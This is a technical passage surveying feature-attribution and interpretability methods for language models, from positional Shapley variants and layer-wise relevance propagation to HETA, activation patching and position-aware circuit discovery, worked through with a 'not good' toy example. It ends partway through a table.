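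On a dataset made up of "not good" and "good not", PoSHAP would give the order-sensitive model the same matrix as OrdShap. If the dataset contained only "not good", the entries for "not" at position 2 and "good" at position 1 would be empty, because PoSHAP depends on real data containing each token at each position. This works for 20 amino acids in peptides of eight to ten units, but most words of a language would appear too rarely at most positions.

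PoSHAP also mixes the effect of position with the effect of context. If "not" usually comes before an adjective at the start of a review and appears in "why not" at the end, its average scores at those two positions differ partly because the surrounding words differ. OrdShap avoids this by using the same words in every arrangement, but many of the texts it gives the model are unnatural.

Hill and colleagues discuss PoSHAP as the closest earlier work and describe OrdShap as, to their knowledge, the first method to separate the effects of value and position. Lu and Datta had already separated occurrence from order in 2022, in work that the OrdShap paper doesn't cite. OrdShap adds a score for each position a token could occupy and a summary of the direction in which the token's contribution changes with position.

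### Effects that a slope hides

In one of Dickinson and Meyer's models, which predicts how large a peptide appears as it drifts through a gas, arginine was especially important at both ends of the chain. A straight line can't describe such a pattern. A token that contributes 1 at the first and last of five positions and 0 in between has a position score of 0 and a value score of 0.4, the same as a token that contributes 0.4 everywhere. The two scores could also fail to show the U-shaped accuracy that researchers have found in some language models with long inputs.

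A slope can also make a sudden change look negligible. Suppose a token contributes 1 at the first of 100 positions and 0 at all the others. The best-fitting line falls by only about 0.0006 per position, or 0.06 over the whole text, even though moving the token from the first position to the second removes its entire contribution. Such patterns appear only in the full matrix, which the faster least-squares method doesn't estimate.

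This could be a serious limitation for decoders, because Ruscio and colleagues found that traces of absolute position are strongest in the first few positions. The OrdShap paper tests only encoders, so it doesn't show how the scores behave under a causal mask. In a decoder, a token near the beginning can influence the vectors of many more later tokens than one near the end can. A word's contribution might therefore change with its position even if its role in the sentence stayed the same, and the position score would combine this effect with that of any change in role.

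Most decoders also lack a mask token, so an analyst would have to choose another filler. OrdShap moves the fillers along with the words, so a filler's position could also affect the scores.

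## Can the left-to-right order replace the average over joining orders?

Order features and OrdShap both need rearranged texts, which are costly to test and often unnatural. Prefix attribution keeps the words in place and also drops the average over joining orders. The tokens join once, in reading order, and each receives the change it brings:

φᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The scores are complete, because the outputs in between cancel when we add them up.

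In the running example, the output is 0 for the empty text, 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good". Prefix attribution, which adds tokens from the left, therefore scores "not" 0 and "good" −1. Context length probing, which adds tokens from the right, gave −2 for "not" and +1 for "good". Averaging the two scores for each word gives the Shapley values, −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". The order-blind model gets the same prefix scores as the order-sensitive one because prefix attribution never changes the word order.

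A prefix score measures how much a token changed the output, given the tokens before it. In a two-word text, the first word's score is its effect on its own, and the second word's score is its own effect plus the whole interaction. "Good" therefore scores +1 − 2 = −1 even though it is positive on its own, and "not" scores 0 even though it matters through the interaction.

If "superb" and "brilliant" are redundant, so that either is enough for a score of +1, the left-to-right order gives all the credit to the word that comes first and none to the other. Swapping the words swaps their credit, although the model treats them alike.

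The scores also depend on how we define the value of an unfinished text. It can be the model's output if the text stopped there, as above, or the average output over its likely continuations. Suppose "not" is followed by "good" 60% of the time, with an output of −1, by "bad" 20% of the time, with an output of +1, and otherwise by something neutral. The average output after "not" is then −0.4. If the average over all reviews is 0, "not" now scores −0.4, because it makes a negative review more likely, and "good" scores the remaining −0.6.

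### Asymmetric Shapley values

Prefix attribution is a special case of a method that Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, introduced to bring causal knowledge into explanations. They let the analyst give each joining order π its own weight w(π):

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [v(i and all features before it in π) − v(all features before i in π)],

where the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley values, and putting all the weight on the reading order gives prefix attribution. Efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom hold for any weights, but symmetry generally doesn't.

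Frye and colleagues deliberately give up symmetry. If one feature fully determines another, the two carry the same information, and symmetry splits the credit equally between them. An analyst who knows that the first caused the second may want to give the first all the credit. The analyst only needs to know part of the causal order, because the method averages equally over all joining orders that put known causes before their effects. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) is about computing such averages efficiently. If the analyst knows the complete order, only one joining order is possible and no average is needed.

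In one experiment, a network used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race joined before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helped predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

In an experiment closer to text, Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent network to detect seizures in one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. When the steps joined in time order, the scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. Each recording was an arbitrary snapshot of a longer signal, so the early steps got the credit because they came first, not because they were more informative.

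At each time step, the running total of the asymmetric scores closely matched the accuracy of a separate model trained only on the steps up to that point. An analyst can therefore use the scores to see how much of a recording is enough for a prediction, but not which parts the network uses when it has the whole recording. Similarly, in a long review that is positive throughout, the opening sentences would probably get most of the attribution.

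### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep equal weights and put the causal knowledge into the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The "do" means that the analyst sets the features in S to their values instead of observing them. Setting them changes the features they cause but leaves their own causes unchanged. The method still averages over all joining orders equally, so all four axioms hold.

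In one of their examples, a model predicts bike rentals from the temperature alone, f = βx₂. The season x₁ affects the temperature, whose expected value in a given season is αx₁. With all averages set to zero, the scores are:

| Method | Season | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional Shapley values | 0 | βx₂ |
| Causal Shapley values | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ |

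Heskes and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model of real bike rentals in Washington. They compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees. The interventional values were almost identical for the two predictions, with the credit going to temperature. In the asymmetric values, the credit went mainly to the season, and in the causal values it was shared between season and temperature.

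They also object that asymmetric values can jump when the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although the first input has no effect on the second. The causal values stay at 1/4 each. The same problem occurs with "not good", where reading order alone assigns the whole interaction to "good".

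Both methods need at least a partial causal order from the user, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package that offers both. Causal Shapley values also require the user to say whether features in the same group share a common cause or influence each other. Heskes and colleagues accept that an asymmetric version may be preferable when causes follow a clear order in time. Text seems at first to have such an order.

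### Is reading order a causal order?

An earlier word in a sentence needn't cause a later one. Someone who writes "an apple" chooses "an" because "apple" comes next. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) used Shapley values to measure how much the words around a target word contributed to predicting its grammatical properties. Averaged over 247 tasks, 58% of the context's contribution came from words before the target and 42% from words after it. Much of the relevant information therefore comes later in the sentence, though this doesn't settle the direction of causation, since an effect can also be informative about its cause.

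More plausibly, the writer's opinion of a film causes all the words of the review. Heskes and colleagues prove that if a common cause explains all the dependence between features, causal Shapley values equal the interventional ones, so reading order does not affect them.

A sentiment model also predicts this common cause from its effects, which creates a further problem for asymmetric values. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that they behave inconsistently when the predicted quantity is a cause of the features. A feature that affects the outcome through a second feature joins first and can receive credit, but if the outcome instead affects the first feature through the second, the second joins first and can take that credit.

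*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes real-world features from the inputs of an algorithm. The words in a writer's mind differ from the tokens a model receives in the same way. However the writer chose the words, changing the first token of a stored prompt doesn't change the second. Since the tokens affect the output but not each other, there is no causal reason to let one join before another.

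The causal mask imposes a one-way order on a decoder's computations, not on the tokens of the prompt. This order makes prefix attribution suitable for showing how a prediction develops as the model processes the prompt, but it doesn't justify giving the first of two redundant words all the credit. It also doesn't limit the analyst to prefixes. Shilpika and colleagues point out that left-to-right probabilities can be combined to calculate the probability of any set of tokens given any other set.

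In text that the model wrote itself, however, generation order is a causal order. The model sampled each token based on the earlier ones, so changing an early token would change the probabilities of later ones.

Heskes and colleagues' formula would then make absent tokens easy to fill in. A program could go from left to right, keep the tokens in the coalition, and sample each absent token from the model given what comes before it. If only "good" is present in "not good", the program samples the first word without conditioning on "good". This doesn't require Bayes' rule, whereas computing conditional Shapley values does.

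### Progressive Inference

*Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) applies prefix attribution to decoders fine-tuned as classifiers. Such a classifier normally computes its answer from the last token's vector. Because of the causal mask, the vector at any earlier position is the same as if the text ended there. Applying the classification layer at every position therefore gives a prediction for every prefix in a single run. The single-pass version scores each word or sentence by the change in the class's logit when it is added to the prefix.

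This shortcut doesn't work directly for the running example, where the review is inside a prompt that ends in "is:". After "not", the model predicts the next word of the review, not a sentiment label. The analyst has to add the prompt's ending to each prefix and run each version separately, but can reuse the prefix's stored keys and values.

The multi-pass version also masks parts of the input. If the analyst masks the second of six words, one run gives predictions for word 1 alone, for words 1 and 3, for words 1, 3 and 4, and so on. The method fits KernelSHAP to predictions from many such runs, so it again averages over joining orders. The causal mask only supplies more coalitions per run. For "not good", the scores return to the Shapley values of −1 and 0 if masking a word has the same effect as deleting it.

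Kariyappa and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which are now several generations old. They used 500 examples from each of seven datasets. Their activation study is an insertion test that starts from a fully masked text. The result is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. The "cheap" methods, which use attention, gradients or relevance propagation, cost no more than about one extra run:

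| Dataset | Single-pass | Best other cheap method | KernelSHAP | Multi-pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 0.951 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| SST-2 | 0.840 | 0.863 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| AG News | 0.817 | 0.855 | 0.778 | 0.867 |
| Twitter, finance | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.847 |
| Twitter, sentiment | 0.747 | 0.687 | 0.816 | 0.887 |
| Twitter, emotion | 0.869 | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.929 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.921 |

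The single-pass version led the low-compute methods on five of the seven datasets, though its lead on the finance tweets was far smaller than the margin of error of about 0.026. The multi-pass version led all methods on all seven. Kariyappa and colleagues found the same pattern when they reversed the test and restored the lowest-scoring parts first.

KernelSHAP and the multi-pass version each used two runs per word or sentence. That is very few for KernelSHAP, which did worse than even the single-pass version on AG News and TrueTeacher. With eight times as many runs, KernelSHAP scored about the same as the multi-pass version on most datasets. The multi-pass version's lead therefore probably comes from more efficient sampling rather than a better way of dividing credit.

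Kariyappa and colleagues also chose masks so that the resulting coalitions would match the mix the Shapley formula requires. This made little difference, changing the activation results by at most about 0.01 in either direction.

### Can a classifier judge an unfinished text?

A prefix prediction is exactly what the classifier would return if the text ended there. Kariyappa and colleagues use it to approximate the prediction for a full-length text with its remaining words masked. They note that the approximation error can vary with the position, the length of the text and the model. The predictions from one run are also correlated because they share their earlier words, but KernelSHAP assumes that the coalitions are sampled independently.

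Fine-tuning on complete texts doesn't determine what the classifier should return for a prefix such as "The film was". The problem is clearest when a task needs two pieces of text. In TrueTeacher, the model judges whether a document supports an assertion, and Kariyappa and colleagues put the assertion first so that the prefixes would make sense. With the document first, the classifier would have had nothing to check the document against until the assertion appeared at the end.

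In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove a related result about reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. The usual training compares only complete responses, so it doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished ones, or prefixes. It therefore allows a reward model that returns 0 for every prefix and the correct score for the full response. Prefix attribution would then give all the credit to the last token, and the total would still be correct. A real reward model may well score prefixes sensibly, but its accuracy on complete responses is not evidence that it does.

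One remedy is to train on prefixes too. Rashid and colleagues do this by labeling the beginning of a preferred response as preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores then reflects how likely one is to lead to a better response than the other.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give a prefix the score of its best possible completion. This would change what an attribution means, because each new token can only rule out completions and so could never receive a positive score. Suppose the highest possible score is +1 and "not bad" achieves it. The best outcome is +1 before and after "not", so "not" scores 0. Adding "good" lowers the best outcome to −1, so "good" scores −2.

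### Prefix scores as a training signal

Later work also uses prefix scores to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model receives one reward for a complete response, and the training method has to divide it among the tokens. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes a reward model's score after each token and credits the token with the change. In the paper's example, a model answers the question of whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse with "Yes", followed by a full sentence. The usual method assigns the whole reward of 0.8 to the end of the response, while RED gives "Yes" the largest share.

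On question answering, Llama and Qwen models trained with these credits earned higher rewards than models trained in the usual way. Li and colleagues argue that even an imperfect division of the reward can lead to good training results, so the higher rewards are weak evidence that the individual credits are faithful. RED also relies on the same prefix scores that Rashid and colleagues show can be arbitrary.

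Other methods base the value of a prefix on how its continuations turn out. *TPPO* (2026) defines a token's true credit as the change it causes in the probability of eventual success. *ProbePO* (2026) estimates the expected reward by sampling continuations from selected points in a response. For one mathematics answer, the credits of its three segments were +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72 with eight samples per point, and +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53 with 32. The signs stayed the same, but the middle segment's penalty shrank by about three quarters. Prefix values estimated by sampling have a clear meaning, but the analyst has to complete the text many times to get a stable score, which uses up much of the computation saved by having a single joining order.

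## How can a token's influence be traced through the layers?

A prefix score shows how much a token changed the prediction when it joined the text, but not how its influence reached the position where the model answers. In "not good", for example, "good" may attend to "not" in one layer, and the final position may receive the result several layers later. Two kinds of methods can trace this route. Backward methods start from the output score and divide it among the vectors of each layer in turn, back to the input. Interventions change a vector or a connection inside the network and measure the effect on the output.

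### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. LRP treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards under a conservation rule. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) puts it, the contributions of the neurons in each layer add up to the logit. In a linear layer, where neuron i sends zᵢⱼ = xᵢWᵢⱼ to neuron j, each neuron gets relevance back in proportion to what it sent:

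Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An activation function that acts on one neuron at a time passes its relevance back unchanged. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, however many tokens the text has.

Early versions for transformers covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped at the attention heads because its aim was to rank heads rather than tokens. Other early implementations skipped the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

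Attention is harder to handle than a linear layer because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. The weights' half then goes back through the softmax to the attention logits, and from there to the queries and keys. Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP can therefore credit a word for directing attention to another word.

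For attention weights αⱼ with logits ℓⱼ, the softmax rule is

R(ℓⱼ) = ℓⱼ [R(αⱼ) − αⱼ Σₖ R(αₖ)].

This is a linear approximation, and it can lose relevance. If two tokens both have a logit of 0, the rule gives each 0 relevance, however much their weights held. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use the same approximation in a related method and accept that it breaks completeness.

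Another problem with equal splitting is that the scores depend on how the network groups its multiplications. You et al. use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the three numbers receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, so integrated gradients would give the same scores.

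The problem also affects "not good". The formula f = b − 2ab, where a and b are 1 when "not" and "good" are present, gives the right score for each text. The network could also compute it as b(1 − 2a). Applying the rules to both versions gives:

| Computation | "not" | "good" | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b − 2ab | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b(1 − 2a) | −1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |

The first version happens to match the Shapley values. In the second, "good" counts against the review, and half a point of relevance goes to the constant 1, which doesn't belong to any word.

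You et al. also compared the two LRP variants with occlusion on BERT sentiment models. CP-LRP agreed with occlusion more closely, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers. However, agreement with occlusion is a debatable goal. The occlusion scores for "not good" add up to −3 instead of −1, so a method that conserves the score can't match them.

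Jantsch and colleagues propagate a vector instead of relevance. They start with the direction in the network's final layer that raises the target token's logit, then find the direction in each earlier layer that would have the same effect. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the direction found for its position. The analyst chooses how much of the signal goes through the queries, keys and values, whereas AttnLRP fixes these shares.

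The method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B by setting the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens to zero, or those of all the other tokens, and combining the two results into one number. On film reviews, the method scored 30.2 and the runner-up, last-layer attention, scored 11.9. On questions about a passage, it led plain average attention by only 74.8 to 72.4. The comparison didn't include AttnLRP.

### Relevance for positions

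All these methods assign the relevance to the words. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that the positional encoding also contributes to the output and should receive a share. They treat each input as a pair, a token embedding Eᵢ and its position Pᵢ, and add rules for assigning relevance to the position.

With learned absolute encoding, the network adds the two vectors before the first layer. The ordinary rule for sums then applies to each coordinate:

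R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ) × R(Pᵢ + Eᵢ).

If the embedding contributes 3 to a coordinate and the position contributes 1, the position receives a quarter of the relevance. Sinusoidal encoding, the fixed absolute scheme of the original transformer, follows the same rule but uses sine and cosine values instead of learned ones. Leaving out the position's share breaks conservation. In three sizes of an image transformer, this share was 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance.

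With rotary encoding there is nothing to add up, because the network multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix in every layer. Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's rule for products, so the rotation at position i receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key:

R(rotation i) = ½ R(rotated query i) + ½ R(rotated key i).

They collect this relevance separately in each layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance on its embedding and on its position in all layers. Because they drop the negative parts, the final scores no longer add up to the output and can't show that a word or its position counted against the prediction.

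Bakish and colleagues illustrate why positions might need a share of the relevance with a two-token model whose output depends only on position. Its queries and keys are zero, its value vectors are constant, and ALiBi, which adjusts attention logits by distance, determines the result. Standard LRP gives both tokens a score of zero because no relevance can pass through the zero weights.

Their rule for ALiBi splits the relevance of the distance i − j between the two position numbers, giving i a share of i/(i − j) and j a share of −j/(i − j). The printed formula omits the minus sign in the second share, but conservation requires it. Oddly, the shares depend on the absolute positions, although ALiBi treats pairs the same distance apart identically. The shares are 3 and −2 for positions 3 and 2, but 103 and −102 for positions 103 and 102.

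In the running example, a position share could separate the two models. Let p be 1 if "not" comes before "good" and 0 otherwise. The order-sensitive model then computes b − 2abp, and the order-blind model b − 2ab:

| Computation | "not" | "good" | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order-sensitive, b − 2(ab)p | −1/2 | +1/2 | −1 |
| Order-sensitive, b − 2a(bp) | −1 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Order-blind, b − 2ab | −1 | 0 | 0 |

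The size of the share again depends on the grouping. The zero in the last row also depends on the order-blind model having no positional input. A real rotary model rotates every query and key, even when order does not matter to the answer. The rule for products gives half the relevance to the rotation, even when the rotation is zero degrees and changes nothing. A position score above zero therefore does not prove that moving the word would change the output. The rules also give no relevance to the causal mask, which is the only source of order information in a decoder without positional encodings.

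Bakish and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In two tests, "generation" and "pruning", they masked tokens according to their relevance and measured the error in the model's output. Lower is better:

| Model and test | AttnLRP | Position relevance only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B, generation | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, pruning | 6.55 | 6.82 | 6.33 |
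| Quantized LLaMA 2 7B, generation | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| Quantized LLaMA 2 7B, pruning | 10.07 | 10.77 | 9.69 |
| TinyLLaMA, generation | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| TinyLLaMA, pruning | 4.03 | 3.95 | 4.08 |

The 51.41% improvement that the paper reports for TinyLLaMA comes from using position relevance alone. The full method improved the generation result by 39% and did slightly worse than AttnLRP on pruning. With LLaMA 3 8B and no fine-tuning, the error fell from 66.4 to 61.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 41.7 to 40.5 on next-token prediction.

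It isn't clear that accounting for position caused these gains. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive relevance layer by layer, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for LLaMA 2 7B. The tests also mask tokens without moving them, so they show that position relevance helps find important words, but not that it measures how much a word's position matters.

### HETA: attention flow, curvature and masking

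Pramanik and colleagues presented Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) at the ICLR conference in 2026 as a method built for decoders. It explains the prediction of one target token and gives each earlier token i the score

Mᵢ (βSᵢ + γIᵢ),

where β and γ are weights, both set to 0.5 in the main experiments.

Mᵢ is a gate based on attention. Attention rollout, an older technique, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much attention flows between two positions along all routes. HETA keeps only the routes that end at the target and weights them by the size of the value vectors they carry. The gates of all tokens add up to 1. Tokens after the target get a gate of 0 because the causal mask blocks every route from them to the target.

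Sᵢ measures curvature using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the embeddings. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the embeddings change, so it can detect an influence even where the gradient is zero. Computing the full matrix would take too much memory, so the method estimates Sᵢ from the Hessian's products with random vectors.

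Iᵢ is a form of occlusion. It masks token i and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original next-token probabilities and the new ones.

None of the three terms can be negative, so HETA can show that "not" and "good" both matter, but not that they have opposite effects. Because the gate multiplies everything else, a token with little attention flow scores low even if masking it would reverse the prediction.

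Pramanik and colleagues report large leads for HETA over nine other methods. On completing word pairs with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on the test that Zhao and Shan had used for ReAGent, and the next best method scored 2.05. Oddly, the HETA table for GPT-J lists only 1.68 for ReAGent, while Zhao and Shan reported 5.40 for this task. Both papers list 1.87 for integrated gradients.

HETA's lead nearly disappears on conventional tests. HETA scored 0.60 on deletion and 0.51 on insertion, while GiLOT, a method missing from the main comparison, scored 0.59 and 0.49, with standard deviations of up to 0.04. Huang and Chan object that the first test removes different amounts of text for different methods, which may explain part of the contrast.

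A more basic problem is that the reported scores for alignment with evidence are outside the possible range. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 texts, each with a story passage followed by a science passage and a question about the science. The score is the attribution on the relevant science tokens minus the attribution on the story, after scaling each text's attributions to add up to 1. Since HETA's attributions can't be negative, the score must lie between −1 and 1, but the table reports 4.80 for GPT-J, 5.10 for Llama 3.1 70B, 4.25 for Phi-3 and 4.65 for Qwen2.5.

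A method with negative scores could exceed 1. For example, scores of +3 on the evidence and −2 on the story add up to 1 but give a result of 5. Negative scores can't explain HETA's values, however. The appendix repeats the definition without mentioning any rescaling, and an earlier manuscript, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, has the same definition and numbers. The values can't come from the measure as defined, though they may come from a different formula that ranks the methods correctly.

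The best evidence for HETA comes from an intervention experiment. Pramanik and colleagues replaced individual context tokens' contributions to the target position and measured how much the target's log-probability fell. On GPT-J, HETA's token ranking correlated at 0.78 with these effects, compared with 0.53 without the gate and 0.41 for plain gradients. The results for Llama were similar.

In another comparison, the five top-ranked tokens included one from the true evidence in 86% of cases. This fell to 77% without the Hessian term, 73% without the masking term and 70% without the gate. The Hessian term, which gives the method its name, therefore contributed least, and it is also slow to compute. For 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens on GPT-J, the full method took 1,280 seconds. Simplifying the Hessian and splitting the text into windows cut this to 610 seconds, but the method may then miss influences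 between distant windows.

### Why second-order sensitivity is not sensitivity to word order

"Second-order" refers to second derivatives, not word order. A model can have zero second derivatives and still depend on word order. Suppose a model scores two-word texts as f = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of the first and second words. All second derivatives are zero, but if the first word has value 1 and the second has value 0, swapping them changes the output from 2 to 1.

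A model that ignores word order can also have large second derivatives. For f = b − 2ab, the mixed second derivative with respect to the two words is −2. If the order-blind model follows this formula, it has the same Hessian as the order-sensitive model. Like the interaction index, the Hessian shows that "not" and "good" interact but not whether "not" has to come first.

HETA's estimate may miss even the interaction. The formula in the main text measures how a token's gradient responds when that token's own embedding changes. In f = b − 2ab, the second derivative with respect to each word alone is 0, so Sᵢ would be 0 for both. The appendix's definition of Sᵢ includes the token's interactions with all the others, and would give each word a value of 2.

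### Activation patching and path patching

Relevance and curvature are calculations about a network that the analyst leaves unchanged. Activation patching changes it. The analyst runs the model on the prompt and on a contrasting prompt, then repeats the first run with one internal vector replaced by its counterpart from the second. If M is the measured output, x the prompt and x′ the contrasting prompt, the effect of a vector or connection e is

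M(x with e taken from x′) − M(x).

Suppose the prompt contains "not good" and the contrasting prompt "very good", which the model scores +1. In an imaginary 15-layer model, "good" attends to "not" in layer 5, and the final position attends to "good" in layer 10. No other attention matters. The score after replacing one vector would be:

| Replaced vector | At "not" | At "good" | At the final position |
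| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input embedding | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After layer 7 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| After layer 12 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The unpatched score is −1, so each +1 marks a position that stores the negation at that depth. The information moves from "not" to "good" and then to the final position, which a single score per input token would not show.

Path patching replaces only what one component sends to another. In the imaginary model, replacing what "not" sends to "good" in layer 5 would make the review positive, while replacing what "not" sends directly to the final position would change nothing. Activation patching can't separate these two paths, because replacing a vector affects every component that uses it.

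When a patch changes the output, replacing the vector caused the change. This is stronger evidence than a relevance score, which depends on rules for dividing credit. A patch with no effect is weaker evidence because another route may carry the same information, just as occlusion can give two redundant words scores of zero.

The effect also depends on the contrasting prompt. If that prompt is "very good", patching the embedding of "not" reverses the score. If it is "not bad", which differs from "not good" only in the second word, patching "not" does nothing because it replaces the vector with an identical one. Patching therefore can't reveal a component that produces the same output in both prompts, however important it is.

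In a decoder, swapping words to test the effect of their order also changes what their vectors contain. In "good not", the vector at "good" contains nothing about "not", because the causal mask prevents "good" from attending to a later word. If the analyst copies this vector into "not good" after layer 7, the imaginary model loses the negation and the score becomes positive. The same would happen in an order-blind model that stores the negation at "good", so the patch doesn't isolate the effect of order.

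### Attention knockout

Attention knockout needs no contrasting prompt. The analyst blocks attention as in occlusion, but only between two chosen positions and in chosen layers. If the analyst blocks it too late, the information has already been copied. That is a mistake in occlusion, but here it helps to find the layer where the copying happens. In the imaginary model, blocking attention from "good" to "not" in layer 5 would make the review positive, while blocking it only from layer 6 onwards would change nothing, so the copying must happen in layer 5.

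The result shows which connection the prediction depends on, although, as with occlusion, part of the effect comes from the extra attention to the remaining tokens. Blocking one connection may again have no effect if the model can use another route.

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* adapts the idea to score each token, optimising an adjustable attention bias instead of blocking attention completely. The paper tested seven popular attribution methods on relevant text hidden in a long irrelevant context. All seven gave noticeable importance to the irrelevant text, and the error grew with input length.

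### Circuits that separate positions

A circuit is the smallest part of a network that can carry out a task by itself. It consists of components, such as attention heads, and the connections, or edges, between them. Manual studies have long distinguished between token positions, but automatic methods usually sum an edge's scores over all positions before deciding whether to keep it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) identifies two errors that result from this summing.

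Scores with opposite signs can cancel. If an edge has an effect of +100 at one position and −100 at another, it looks useless. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They ranked the edges with and without each error and compared the top 1%:

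| Comparison | Top edges that differ | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With and without cancellation | 17.1% | 0.76 |
| Control | 3.9% | 0.99 |
| With and without overcounting of small effects | 17.5% | 0.77 |
| Control | 3.6% | 0.98 |

The controls compare rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

Testing every edge at every position by patching would take too long, because each edge needs its own run of the model. Haklay and colleagues count three edges for each pair of positions in each attention head, one each for the query, key and value. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a 12-token prompt has about 34,000 of these edges and a 1,000-token prompt has about 216 million.

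Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, estimates the effects instead. It first replaces one query, key or value with its counterpart from the contrasting prompt and recalculates the output of that attention head, including the softmax. It then multiplies the change by the gradient of the final score:

effect ≈ (new head output − old head output) · gradient of M.

The calculation is exact inside the head but uses a linear approximation for the effect on later layers, so the estimate is not itself a causal result. To test a finished circuit, the researchers disable all edges outside it and check whether the model still behaves as before.

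The first test of position-aware circuits used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 41. In the contrasting prompts, the starting year ended in 01. The test used 500 examples to find the circuit and 500 to evaluate it. The position-aware circuits matched the full model about as well as ordinary circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit without positions has to include each edge at every position.

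These prompts all have the same number of tokens, with the same role at each position. For data without this alignment, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, a list of labelled spans that every example contains. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, even though they differ in length. The method adds up the edge scores within each pair of spans and averages them over the examples. In tests with two language models and three tasks, schemas gave a better balance between circuit size and faithfulness than ignoring positions. Schemas written and applied by a language model worked about as well as human ones.

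Adding up scores within a span can bring back cancellation on a smaller scale. Results also vary with the choice of circuit-finding algorithm. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects thirteen algorithms in one library so analysts can run them on the same data and compare the results with matched baselines.

The main restriction for studying word order is that a schema's spans must appear in the same order in every example. A position-aware circuit can show that a head does different things at "not" and "good", but a single schema can't cover both "not good" and "good not". "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money" fit the same schema because only the names swap places, so the analyst can use one sentence as the contrasting prompt for the other.

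## What is being explained once the model reads its own output?

A circuit describes how a model makes one prediction, but most answers require many predictions. The model reads each word it has written before it chooses the next, so every generated token becomes an input. A prompt word can therefore influence the end of an answer directly, when the model attends to it, or indirectly, by changing what the model writes earlier in the answer.

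Suppose a model reads the review "not good", writes a one-word note, and then gives a verdict that always follows the note: "negative" after "disliked" and "positive" after "liked". It writes "disliked" with a probability of 0.9 for "not good" but only 0.1 for "good". In this case it wrote "disliked" and then "negative". To find out how much "not" contributed, an analyst can remove it and measure any of these changes:

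| Quantity measured | With "not" | Without "not" | Score of "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
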